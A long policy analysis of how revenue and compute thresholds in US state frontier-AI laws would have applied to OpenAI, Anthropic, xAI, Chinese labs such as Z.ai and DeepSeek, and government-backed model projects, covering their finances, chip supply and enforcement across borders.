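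The same documents forecast $200 million in revenue for 2023. If that forecast had been right, OpenAI would have stayed below the threshold throughout 2024 as well. But ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, sold far better than expected. Bend Bulletin puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $1 billion in August 2023, $1.3 billion in mid-October and $1.6 billion by the end of the year, so the last five months alone brought in roughly $540 million. Under today's rule, OpenAI would have met the revenue test for a large developer on 1 January 2024, nine and a half months after it released GPT-4.

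Anthropic would have stayed below the line for much longer. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts its run rate (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) at $87 million in January 2024. Sales were growing, so 2023 revenue was presumably lower. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 2024 revenue as $400 million. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, which implies about $380 million for 2024. On either figure, Anthropic would have been a low-revenue developer throughout 2024 and 2025.

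Anthropic spent as much as a large company in those years. Dina puts its computing and infrastructure costs at $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure, which would mean it spent about $2.4 billion in 2024, roughly six times its revenue. Its operating loss in 2024 was $2.98 billion.

Anthropic took in less than $500 million in 2024, so the statutes' revenue test, which counts what a company took in over a calendar year, would not have covered it in 2025. Using its run rate would wrongly suggest that it was covered. Futurum Group's figure for December 2024 is $1 billion, and Sacra's *xAI vs OpenAI vs Anthropic* lists $1 billion as the company's revenue for the whole year. Anthropic then earned $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, but under the calendar-year rule this would not have changed its status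 until 1 January 2026. California's law took effect that day, so in practice Anthropic was never exempt.

The exemption would have mattered if the law had started a year earlier. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had not found that the model could meaningfully help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could not rule this out. Anthropic's sales the previous year were below $500 million, yet it had built a model that it thought might pose the kind of danger the state laws are meant to address.

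The compute test might not have covered Anthropic either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 a chip-hour, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold in the American state laws. Both GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have exceeded the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25.

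### Grok 3 and the affiliate rule

Grok 3 is a better test of the revenue condition because its training compute was high enough. The Center for Data Innovation describes it as the first model to pass the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. xAI never published the figure. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, infers from the number of chips in xAI's cluster that training took a massive amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model would still pass the threshold if the true figure were half that. Grok 3 advanced the state of the art when xAI was less than two years old.

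xAI had almost no sales when it trained the model. Sacra's *Grok Integration Fueled xAI Revenue* estimates a run rate of about $100 million at the end of 2024, so revenue for the full year was probably lower still. Taken alone, xAI in February 2025 closely resembled the invented company of the first section and would have owed only the light duties.

The affiliate rule changes this result. In March 2025 xAI merged with X, the social network that Elon Musk also owned, in an all-stock deal. According to the encyclopedia article *xAI (company)*, the deal valued X at $33 billion and xAI at $80 billion and placed both under a single holding company. Press estimates put X's 2024 revenue at well over $2 billion, several times the threshold, so the merged group was almost certainly large.

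xAI may have met the revenue threshold even without the merger. Companies with the same controlling owner are affiliates, so if Musk controlled both xAI and X in 2024, X's revenue counted towards xAI's total from the start. So did the larger revenue of SpaceX, his rocket company. On this reading, xAI was already a large frontier developer when it released Grok 3. SpaceX bought xAI outright in February 2026, and the AI business has since grown well past the threshold by itself. Its quarterly revenue reached $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

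So the law would have covered xAI because its founder controlled other companies with large sales. His personal fortune would not have counted. In November 2025 the press reported that Project Prometheus, a new AI company with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as co-chief executive, had $6.2 billion in funding, partly from Bezos. Amazon's revenue would probably not count towards the new company's total, because Bezos owns less than a tenth of Amazon and no longer runs it.

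Large corporate investors can stay outside the rule in the same way. Under terms Kahn reported in 2023, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, but the board of OpenAI's nonprofit kept control. Anthropic planned to go public with a similar separation between investment and control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders "are primarily strategic business partners", and an arrangement that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the general vote. A court could still disregard such arrangements if a partner held power in practice.

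### What paid for the computing

OpenAI began with donors, who pledged $1 billion in 2015, though Kahn notes that tax records show the nonprofit received only a fraction of it. Computing soon cost tens of millions of dollars, and Microsoft became the main source of money, with $3 billion before 2023 and up to $10 billion more that January. Much of this was reportedly credit for Microsoft's cloud. Fortune (2024) described computing bought from Microsoft as OpenAI's biggest cost. OpenAI couldn't pay salaries with the credit, but salaries were a small part of its budget.

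Anthropic started with venture capital. Sacra's *Anthropic* records a first round of $124 million in May 2021, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Amazon later committed $8 billion and Google about $3 billion, and both supply it with computing power. Its later rounds included $13 billion in September 2025 and $65 billion in May 2026.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, so it used a net total of about $10 billion of outside money to reach the frontier. That total was probably several billion dollars higher at its peak, because operations generated $6.6 billion in cash during the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The $10 billion is one of the few available figures for what it costs a startup to reach the frontier and stay there, and it is many times the cost of a single training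 run.

xAI relied on its founder's reputation, wealth and other companies. *Timeline of xAI* records $134.7 million raised in late 2023 and a search for $6 billion by the following May. It raised that sum and then another $6 billion in December 2024. By January 2026 the total was $42.7 billion, according to Zou of Contrary Research, which studies private companies. X and SpaceX were among the first customers. The company was also spending very quickly: Sacra cites a report that it burned about $1 billion a month in mid-2025. At its sales pace of late 2024, it would have needed ten years to earn that much.

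Investors provide such sums because they expect revenue later, which limits how long a successful laboratory stays exempt. In the a16z conversation *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller and Perault mention a company with few employees that reached a $500 million run rate after about 15 months. They see a flaw in California's rule because it would give such a young company the same duties as Google. They also say a few doctoral students can sometimes raise over $100 million and train a model that some people would call frontier. At $2 a chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a little short of the legal threshold.

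Appenzeller and Perault defend a revenue test mainly by arguing that small teams lack the lawyers to handle complex rules. They describe companies of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. The argument is reasonable for such a company, but much weaker for OpenAI in 2022, with expected costs of $545 million, or Anthropic in 2024, with a loss of nearly $3 billion. Either could have paid for a safety framework and an annual audit with a tiny fraction of its computing budget.

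### Laboratories with money and few sales

Several newer companies are in the position OpenAI and Anthropic were once in. The figures below come from company announcements and press reports up to early 2026, and these companies may have raised more money or trained more models since.

| Laboratory | Money raised | Computing | Models and products | Status by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (US and Israel, founded 2024) | $3 billion | Google's AI chips, through its cloud | None released | No sales; investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025 |
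| Thinking Machines (US, 2025) | $2 billion | Agreement with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of its systems | Tinker, a paid service for fine-tuning open-weight models | Several co-founders had left for Meta and OpenAI |
| Reflection AI (US, 2024) | Over $2 billion | Size not disclosed; Nvidia is a lead investor | A tool for understanding code | Planned a frontier open-weight model for 2026 |
| Mistral (France, 2023) | About €2.8 billion | 18,000 Nvidia chips planned for a French data centre | A large family of models, many open-weight | Run rate above $400 million |

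Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it to build a superintelligent system without selling products along the way. Sutskever has argued that its budget is closer to those of the leading companies than it looks, because they spend much of their money on serving customers and it has no customers. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million. Even if the research before the run costs nine times as much, as in Appenzeller and Perault's upper estimate, the total would be $1.9 billion. Safe Superintelligence has raised enough for that, and Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have raised just about enough.

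It is unknown whether any of them has trained such a model. If Safe Superintelligence did so and kept the model for its own research, California would not require it to provide a transparency report or any assessment of the risks. Under Reflection AI's plans, by contrast, outsiders could test the model, but no one could withdraw it.

Mistral is the closest to outgrowing the exemption. In early 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expected sales to exceed €1 billion that year, which would put the company over the revenue threshold from 1 January 2027. Even then, the heavier duties would apply only if it had a frontier model. Mistral said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. These do arithmetic as fast as the H100, so at the rate assumed in the previous section they would perform about 10^25 useful FLOP in 100 days. They would take nearly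 three years to reach 10^26, so the compute test keeps Mistral out of the American rules.

Investors have continued to fund companies at an even earlier stage. Humans&, whose founders came from Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million in January 2026, and AMI Labs, founded by the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion two months later. Neither had a product. Some of these companies are pursuing methods other than larger language models, so their funding won't necessarily produce a frontier model as the laws define it.

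### Inflection, Adept and Stability AI

Of the many well-funded laboratories that never grew into another OpenAI, Inflection came closest. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it with two partners in 2022, and it raised about $1.5 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. In March 2024 it announced Inflection-2.5, a model it said reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, Inflection-2.5 took 8 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

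Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's technology. Inflection's chatbot had users but did not bring in enough revenue to pay for the next, larger model. What remained of the company turned to selling services to businesses. Lack of money ended the attempt, but by then Inflection had come close to matching the best public models despite negligible sales.

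Adept ended in a similar way at an earlier stage. It had raised about $415 million to build software agents that operate a computer for their user, and had published only small models. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and part of the team. Adept said that if it had kept building its own general models, it would have had to focus much of its attention on fundraising.

Stability AI, a London company, became famous in 2022 for releasing Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that makes images. It raised about $100 million that autumn and spent heavily on rented computing power. In the first quarter of 2024 it reportedly had revenue of less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million, and it owed nearly $100 million to cloud providers and other suppliers. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned that March. New investors rescued the company in June, after suppliers agreed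 to forgive the debt. Stable Diffusion remained available throughout because thousands of people already had copies.

In all three cases the company could pay for one generation of models but not the next. A frontier laboratory without revenue is therefore unlikely to last long unless it has a patron as rich as Musk or Microsoft. The leading researchers of Inflection and Adept moved to companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales, where the revenue test for regulation would cover their later work. But a model can appear and spread within the few years that investors are willing to wait. These six histories can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the companies are among the best-known startups of the period and nobody has a full list of those that tried.

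### Gaps in the financial record

Private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish their revenue. The histories of Anthropic and xAI are now clearer mainly because Anthropic and SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. The record of OpenAI's early revenue depends on leaks. Fortune (2024) attributed the limited view of OpenAI's finances to late filings and the number of related companies. OpenAI's parent nonprofit reported net assets of just over $21 million at the end of 2023, while the business under it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024.

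Leaked figures for past revenue have proved fairly accurate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which reconstructed the company's accounts from public reports before the real filing, gave revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Sacra reports the official figure as $4.73 billion. Figures for capital are less consistent. Sacra's total for Anthropic is about $125 billion, $16 billion below Mowshowitz's. Neither kind of error would move any company in the first table across the revenue line, except perhaps Anthropic in 2024, which was within about $100 million of it.

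A developer can have a frontier model months before releasing it, so measuring revenue at release can be too late. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it. Counting from the end of training, the previous year's revenue would be that of 2021, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

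## Chinese labs with small revenues and near-frontier models

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the threshold for a large developer under California's law. In June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI rated it about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

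### Z.ai's accounts

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. CAISI found that the company's revenue had doubled every year since 2022, which implies about $13 million in 2022. Investors valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at $65 billion in July, about 600 times its 2025 revenue.

Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million), five times as much as a year earlier. The company spent $317 million on research and development, more than twice its revenue, and lost about $308 million. Its research and development budget for those six months would have covered a training run of 10^26 FLOP, at about $190 million, and left about $127 million for everything else.

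Sales then rose quickly. *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, put the run rate of Z.ai's main business, selling online access to its models, at $250 million in March and $1.6 billion in August. August alone brought in more than the first six months of the year, so revenue for 2026 has probably already passed $500 million. Under the calendar-year rule, that could not change Z.ai's status before 1 January 2027, so it was still a low-revenue developer when it released GLM-5.2 and, in August, the stronger GLM-5.3.

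Z.ai's models probably fall below the states' compute threshold as well. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from the same month, uses 18 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, that is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3, and would cost around $6 million in rented H100 time. The original GLM-5, from February 2026, used about 40 billion parameters per token and 28.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-5.3 has about the same total size, and its later training would have had to use about 14 times as much compute as GLM-5's to bring the total to 10^26 FLOP.

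That later training seems to have been modest. Z.ai told its shareholders that GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2 and differs only in a month of expanded post-training, mostly reinforcement learning on long tasks. GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more of the company's own coding tasks than GLM-5.2 did. If Z.ai's account is accurate, a lab can make a model much more capable in a month without training a new base model or getting much closer to a legal threshold set in FLOP.

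### Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax

Three other Chinese startups have strong models and modest sales. Most of the run rates below are estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group, as reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (September 2026).

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Run rate, autumn 2026 | Value | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM models) | $105 million | $1.8 billion | $65 billion in July | Listed in Hong Kong |
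| Moonshot (Kimi) | Not published | $1 billion | About $50 billion | Private; Alibaba is a large minority investor |
| DeepSeek | Not published | $500 million to $1 billion | $74 billion (reported) | Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer |
| MiniMax | Under $100 million | $800 million | About $16 billion | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Over $130 billion, all businesses | $2.4 billion from AI models | Not comparable | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |

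MiniMax's revenue for 2025 must have been below $100 million, because Huxiu reports an annual run rate of $100 million in December, after a year of growth. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $116.6 million, up 283%, while its adjusted loss more than doubled, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half*. Rhodium estimates DeepSeek's revenue at $500 million, while Epoch AI estimates about $1 billion. DeepSeek publishes no accounts that would show which is right.

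The affiliate rule could bring DeepSeek over the revenue threshold. Liang founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, and if he controls both, California would add the fund's revenue to DeepSeek's. Press reports in January 2026 put High-Flyer's assets at about $10 billion and its average return for 2025 at 57%, and an industry estimate of its fees for the year exceeded $700 million. If that estimate is right, DeepSeek passes the revenue test because of High-Flyer, much as xAI did because of X and SpaceX. Moonshot has a weaker link to Alibaba, which disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company for $800 million. Later investors have presumably reduced that share, which probably falls short of control.

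Alibaba took in 996 billion yuan ($137 billion) in the year to March 2025, mostly from online shopping and cloud computing. Its AI models bring in only slightly more than Z.ai's, but the company's total revenue is high enough that training a single Qwen model with more than 10^26 FLOP would make it a large frontier developer under all three state laws.

Publishing weights also helps keep the startups' revenue low. In late August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash and began selling access to the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A day later, 12 other companies were also selling access, and by mid-September there were 26, eight of them charging less than Z.ai. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, Zhang's summary of Epoch AI research, reports that Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use rose by 17%. DeepSeek receives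 only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. The developer of a popular open-weight model can therefore have far less revenue than a closed competitor whose model is no more widely used.

The labs have begun to look for ways to charge other companies for hosting their models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July under a licence that requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a commercial agreement. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a milder condition in Z.ai's licence, aimed at hosting companies with revenue above $10 billion. Zhang notes that the law is unsettled on whether anyone can own copyright in model weights, so a cloud company might refuse to pay.

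### How the laboratories pay for training

Shareholders pay for most of these labs' spending. Z.ai raised more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) from its listing and a later share sale, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Most of that must have arrived after June, when the company held only 4 billion yuan in cash. The same article puts MiniMax's research spending at 2.5 times its revenue, which comes to about $290 million for half a year. DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's profits at first and is now preparing to list in Shanghai.

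Z.ai also relies partly on debt. At the end of June it had 2.2 billion yuan in bank loans, mostly unsecured, which was three times as much as six months before. It also owed 1.4 billion yuan for computing services. Banks rarely lend this much without collateral to a company whose losses are more than twice its revenue. State banks dominate lending in China and may have been following government policy, though the company's very large market value could also have reassured lenders.

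Local governments have invested directly. In March 2025, state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to press reports. That was an important sum for a company with yearly sales of around $50 million, but small compared with what the company later raised on the stock market. The state is also a customer. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from installing models on clients' own computers, and Zhang lists government agencies, state-owned companies and banks among those clients. By the first half of 2026, the share of revenue from these installations had fallen to 13.5%.

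Subsidies for computing are harder to measure. Many Chinese cities give AI companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting chips. Shanghai, where MiniMax has its headquarters, announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025. Some provinces offer cheap electricity to data centres that use Chinese chips. Z.ai's accounts show little sign of large cash grants. Chinese companies usually record such grants as "other income", which for Z.ai was 41 million yuan in the first half of 2026, under 2% of its research spending. The company attributed the rise in this income mainly to bank interest. But if a government subsidises a data centre and the data centre lowers its prices, the benefit appears in a customer's accounts only as lower computing costs.

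### Scarce chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by then, which gave DeepSeek a head start over other Chinese startups. The US government also put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share held by Chinese owners at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by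 the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in the country.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally permit this, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. None of the ownership figures include these rented chips.

Chinese chips fill little of the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, which China cannot yet make in large quantities. Without foreign supplies of this memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as China will make that year, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's large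 data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee.

However, a single frontier training run needs only a small share of China's computing supply. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of that supply, the total is about 2 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs about 29,000 of them, or 1.5%. The shortage therefore does not stop a well-funded Chinese laboratory from training a frontier model as the state laws define it. It mostly limits how many experiments the laboratory can run beforehand and how many customers it can serve afterwards. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

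The strain is clearest in serving customers. Z.ai said in its results that demand for its models has exceeded its computing supply since February 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new users after it released Kimi K3. Z.ai has responded by running its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, whose limited memory its engineers had to work around. The company says its cost per token has fallen by 80% since January.

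Training on Chinese chips is harder, and most labs still depend on Nvidia for training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim alongside leaked remarks by Liang about DeepSeek's hardware. If the claim is true, export controls make training in China slower and more expensive but can no longer prevent it.

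The United States could also ease the shortage by allowing chip exports. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Low revenue and foreign location

Suppose Z.ai had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. If it were based in San Francisco, only its low revenue would exempt it from the full duties, and a lower revenue threshold would end that exemption. But Z.ai is based in Beijing, where California would have trouble enforcing the duties, so a lower threshold might change nothing.

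California's law treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available for others to use, copy or modify. A Chinese company that uploaded the weights of a frontier model to Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, would therefore have to issue a transparency report. The state could fine a large developer that failed to do so only if it first showed that a California court had jurisdiction over the developer.

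Under the US Constitution, a state's courts can usually hear a suit against an out-of-state company only if the company deliberately did business with people in the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped a New Jersey worker from suing a British manufacturer there over an injury from its machine, because the manufacturer had sold to the United States through a distributor but had not aimed its business at New Jersey. A developer that only posts weights for anyone to download could make the same argument. That argument has been weaker in California since 2025, when a federal appeals court ruled in *Briskin v. Shopify* that a Californian could sue the Canadian company Shopify in California over tracking software on his phone, even though Shopify treated all states alike. It is unclear how courts would apply either case to published weights.

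Even if California or New York won a case, it would have to collect the fine from money within reach of American courts, because courts in most countries refuse to collect fines for a foreign government. Whether there is such money depends on how the company earns its revenue. MiniMax gets about 61% of its revenue outside China, Z.ai perhaps 40%, and Moonshot more than half. Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting Kimi K3. If it gets those deals, a court could order the American companies to pay a penalty out of what they owe Moonshot. A developer that publishes weights and sells nothing in the United States would have no such income for a court to seize.

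The state laws impose duties on whoever trains a model, so Hugging Face has no duties under them for hosting a foreign model, and neither does an American company that runs it unchanged. If a state cannot enforce its law against the foreign developer, these laws may not require anyone in the United States to assess the model.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules on generative AI, interim measures in force since August 2023, have no revenue or compute threshold. They apply to any company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 technical document, now a national standard, lists 31 risks to check for and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

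Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax all have to meet these Chinese rules, regardless of their revenue. But the rules mostly concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. They do not require the tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks that a large developer in California must describe in its framework. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, issued by a Chinese standards committee in September 2025, lists both dangers, along with loss of human control, but it is voluntary. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory that kept a dangerous model to itself would have little to report, as in California.

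### Voluntary measures and the delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks by February 2025, but Zhipu missed the deadline. DeepSeek did not sign, but it joined a similar pledge by Chinese companies in December 2024. It also added safety tests when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in 2025.

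Z.ai took the most concrete step with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3*, the description it published with the weights, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". However, it had trained the model on cyber tasks, so it was aiming for some improvement.

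The delay applied only to the weights. SemiAnalysis reports that customers could already use the model through Z.ai's own services, and quotes Z.ai's promise that the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks". Z.ai restricted the most sensitive abilities to selected security partners. It told shareholders that Chinese security teams had tried to break the model's safeguards before the release, and that outside professionals had assessed its high-risk abilities, but it did not name them. By 2 September the weights were public and people had downloaded them more than 94,000 times.

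This was more than Z.ai had done before. CAISI found that the company had reported no cybersecurity or safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, but it published several cybersecurity scores for GLM-5.3. Z.ai also gave the maintainers of open-source software free help in finding flaws. By its own count, its models had found 2,436 flaws, which it was reporting to China's national vulnerability databases. Security researchers have long been wary of one of those databases, CNNVD, because a body under the Ministry of State Security runs it and could learn of flaws before anyone has fixed them.

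Two weeks gave defenders some time to repair their software, but the access restrictions could not continue after the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require of organisations before they can use the companies' most capable models for security work. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

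## State-backed labs, public supercomputers and pooled computing

State investors own small stakes in some Chinese laboratories, but other governments have paid for whole models. So have universities, charities and volunteers. Most of these models were not meant to earn money. The table lists some of the largest. Most of its compute figures come from the six-FLOP rule, and most of its comparisons come from the developers' own tests.

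| Model and release | Main public backer | Training compute | Level at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | French research agencies | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Below GPT-3 (2020) |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | Abu Dhabi government | 3.8 × 10^24 | Between GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) |
| LLM-jp-3 172B, December 2024 | Japanese government | 2.2 × 10^24 | Above GPT-3.5 in Japanese |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Swiss federal universities and supercomputing centre | 6.7 × 10^24 | About level with Llama 3 (2024) |
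| K2-V2, December 2025 | Abu Dhabi's AI university | 5 × 10^24 | Above Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (2024) |
| Sarvam 105B, February 2026 | Indian government (chips) | About 7 × 10^23 | Near DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) on some tests |
| Motif 3, August 2026 | South Korean government (chips) | Unknown | Tenth in the world on one index |

The models whose compute is known all used less than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. The American thresholds are higher, so the American laws would not have covered these models, whatever their developers' revenue.

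BigScience, a collaboration of over 1,000 researchers organised by the company Hugging Face, built BLOOM. French agencies gave it about €3 million worth of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer, where training ran for three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. The training used about a sixth as much compute as that of PaLM, Google's largest model that spring. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute rented up to 4,096 A100s from Amazon to train Falcon 180B, using ten times as much compute as BLOOM. By the institute's own account, Falcon 180B was less than a year behind OpenAI, closer than most later state projects have come.

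### Why Apertus trailed

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus language models with the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the main training run took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a public research machine with 10,752 Nvidia GH200s. At the October 2026 price for H100s, those hours would cost about $16 million. Anthropic spent 27 times that amount on computing in 2023.

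Budget can't be the whole explanation, because Apertus used twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, a much better model released nine months earlier. Openness doesn't explain the gap either, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones.

The Swiss team's goals explain part of the difference. It trained on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. It used only openly available data and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if they opted out after the page was collected. These choices help speakers of Romansh and people who care about copyright, but they do little to raise scores in mathematics or programming. The team also chose a design that uses all 70 billion parameters for every token, instead of a mixture of experts like DeepSeek-V3's,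 and postponed reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Apertus 1.5 added reasoning in 2026, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site, about two years after OpenAI's first reasoning model. People had downloaded Apertus four million times by its first anniversary, but weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

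Research supercomputers have their own technical problems. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe slow storage, a driver bug that made performance erratic and an operating system fault that crashed nodes. Their core team had 17 people, whereas OpenAI had around 300 employees when it was testing GPT-4.

A European project met similar problems on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. Hundreds of projects share the machine, whereas a commercial laboratory would have designed its cluster for training large models from the start. The EUROPA consortium won a European Union competition to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that handles all 24 official EU languages. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes the consortium's tests with a 952-billion-parameter model. At first each chip processed 90 tokens a second,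 which by the six-FLOP rule is under 2% of its theoretical peak. After much work on the software, the figure rose to about 1,300 tokens a second, or roughly 26% of the peak.

The Swiss team tested the finished models by hand for risks including help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and found nothing that justified a delay. It acknowledged that anyone could train the safeguards out of an open-weight model.

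### The Gulf, India, Japan and South Korea

Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, released K2 Think in September 2025 with the technology group G42. It builds on an open-weight model from Alibaba, which had already paid for most of the training. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that flawed tests had inflated K2 Think's reported results in mathematics. Three months later, the university released K2-V2, which it had built from scratch.

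In India the state supplies chips to private companies, which build the models. The government promised the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for six months in 2025, enough for about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Sarvam's largest model has 105 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion per token, and its final training run used roughly 3% of the promised compute. If Sarvam received all of it, experiments and smaller models presumably used much of the rest.

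Japan's National Institute of Informatics focused on Japanese, and its 172-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3.5 in that language two years after GPT-3.5's release. In December 2025, the press reported a much larger plan, in which the government would put about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years into a new company, with SoftBank among the participants, to build a trillion-parameter model.

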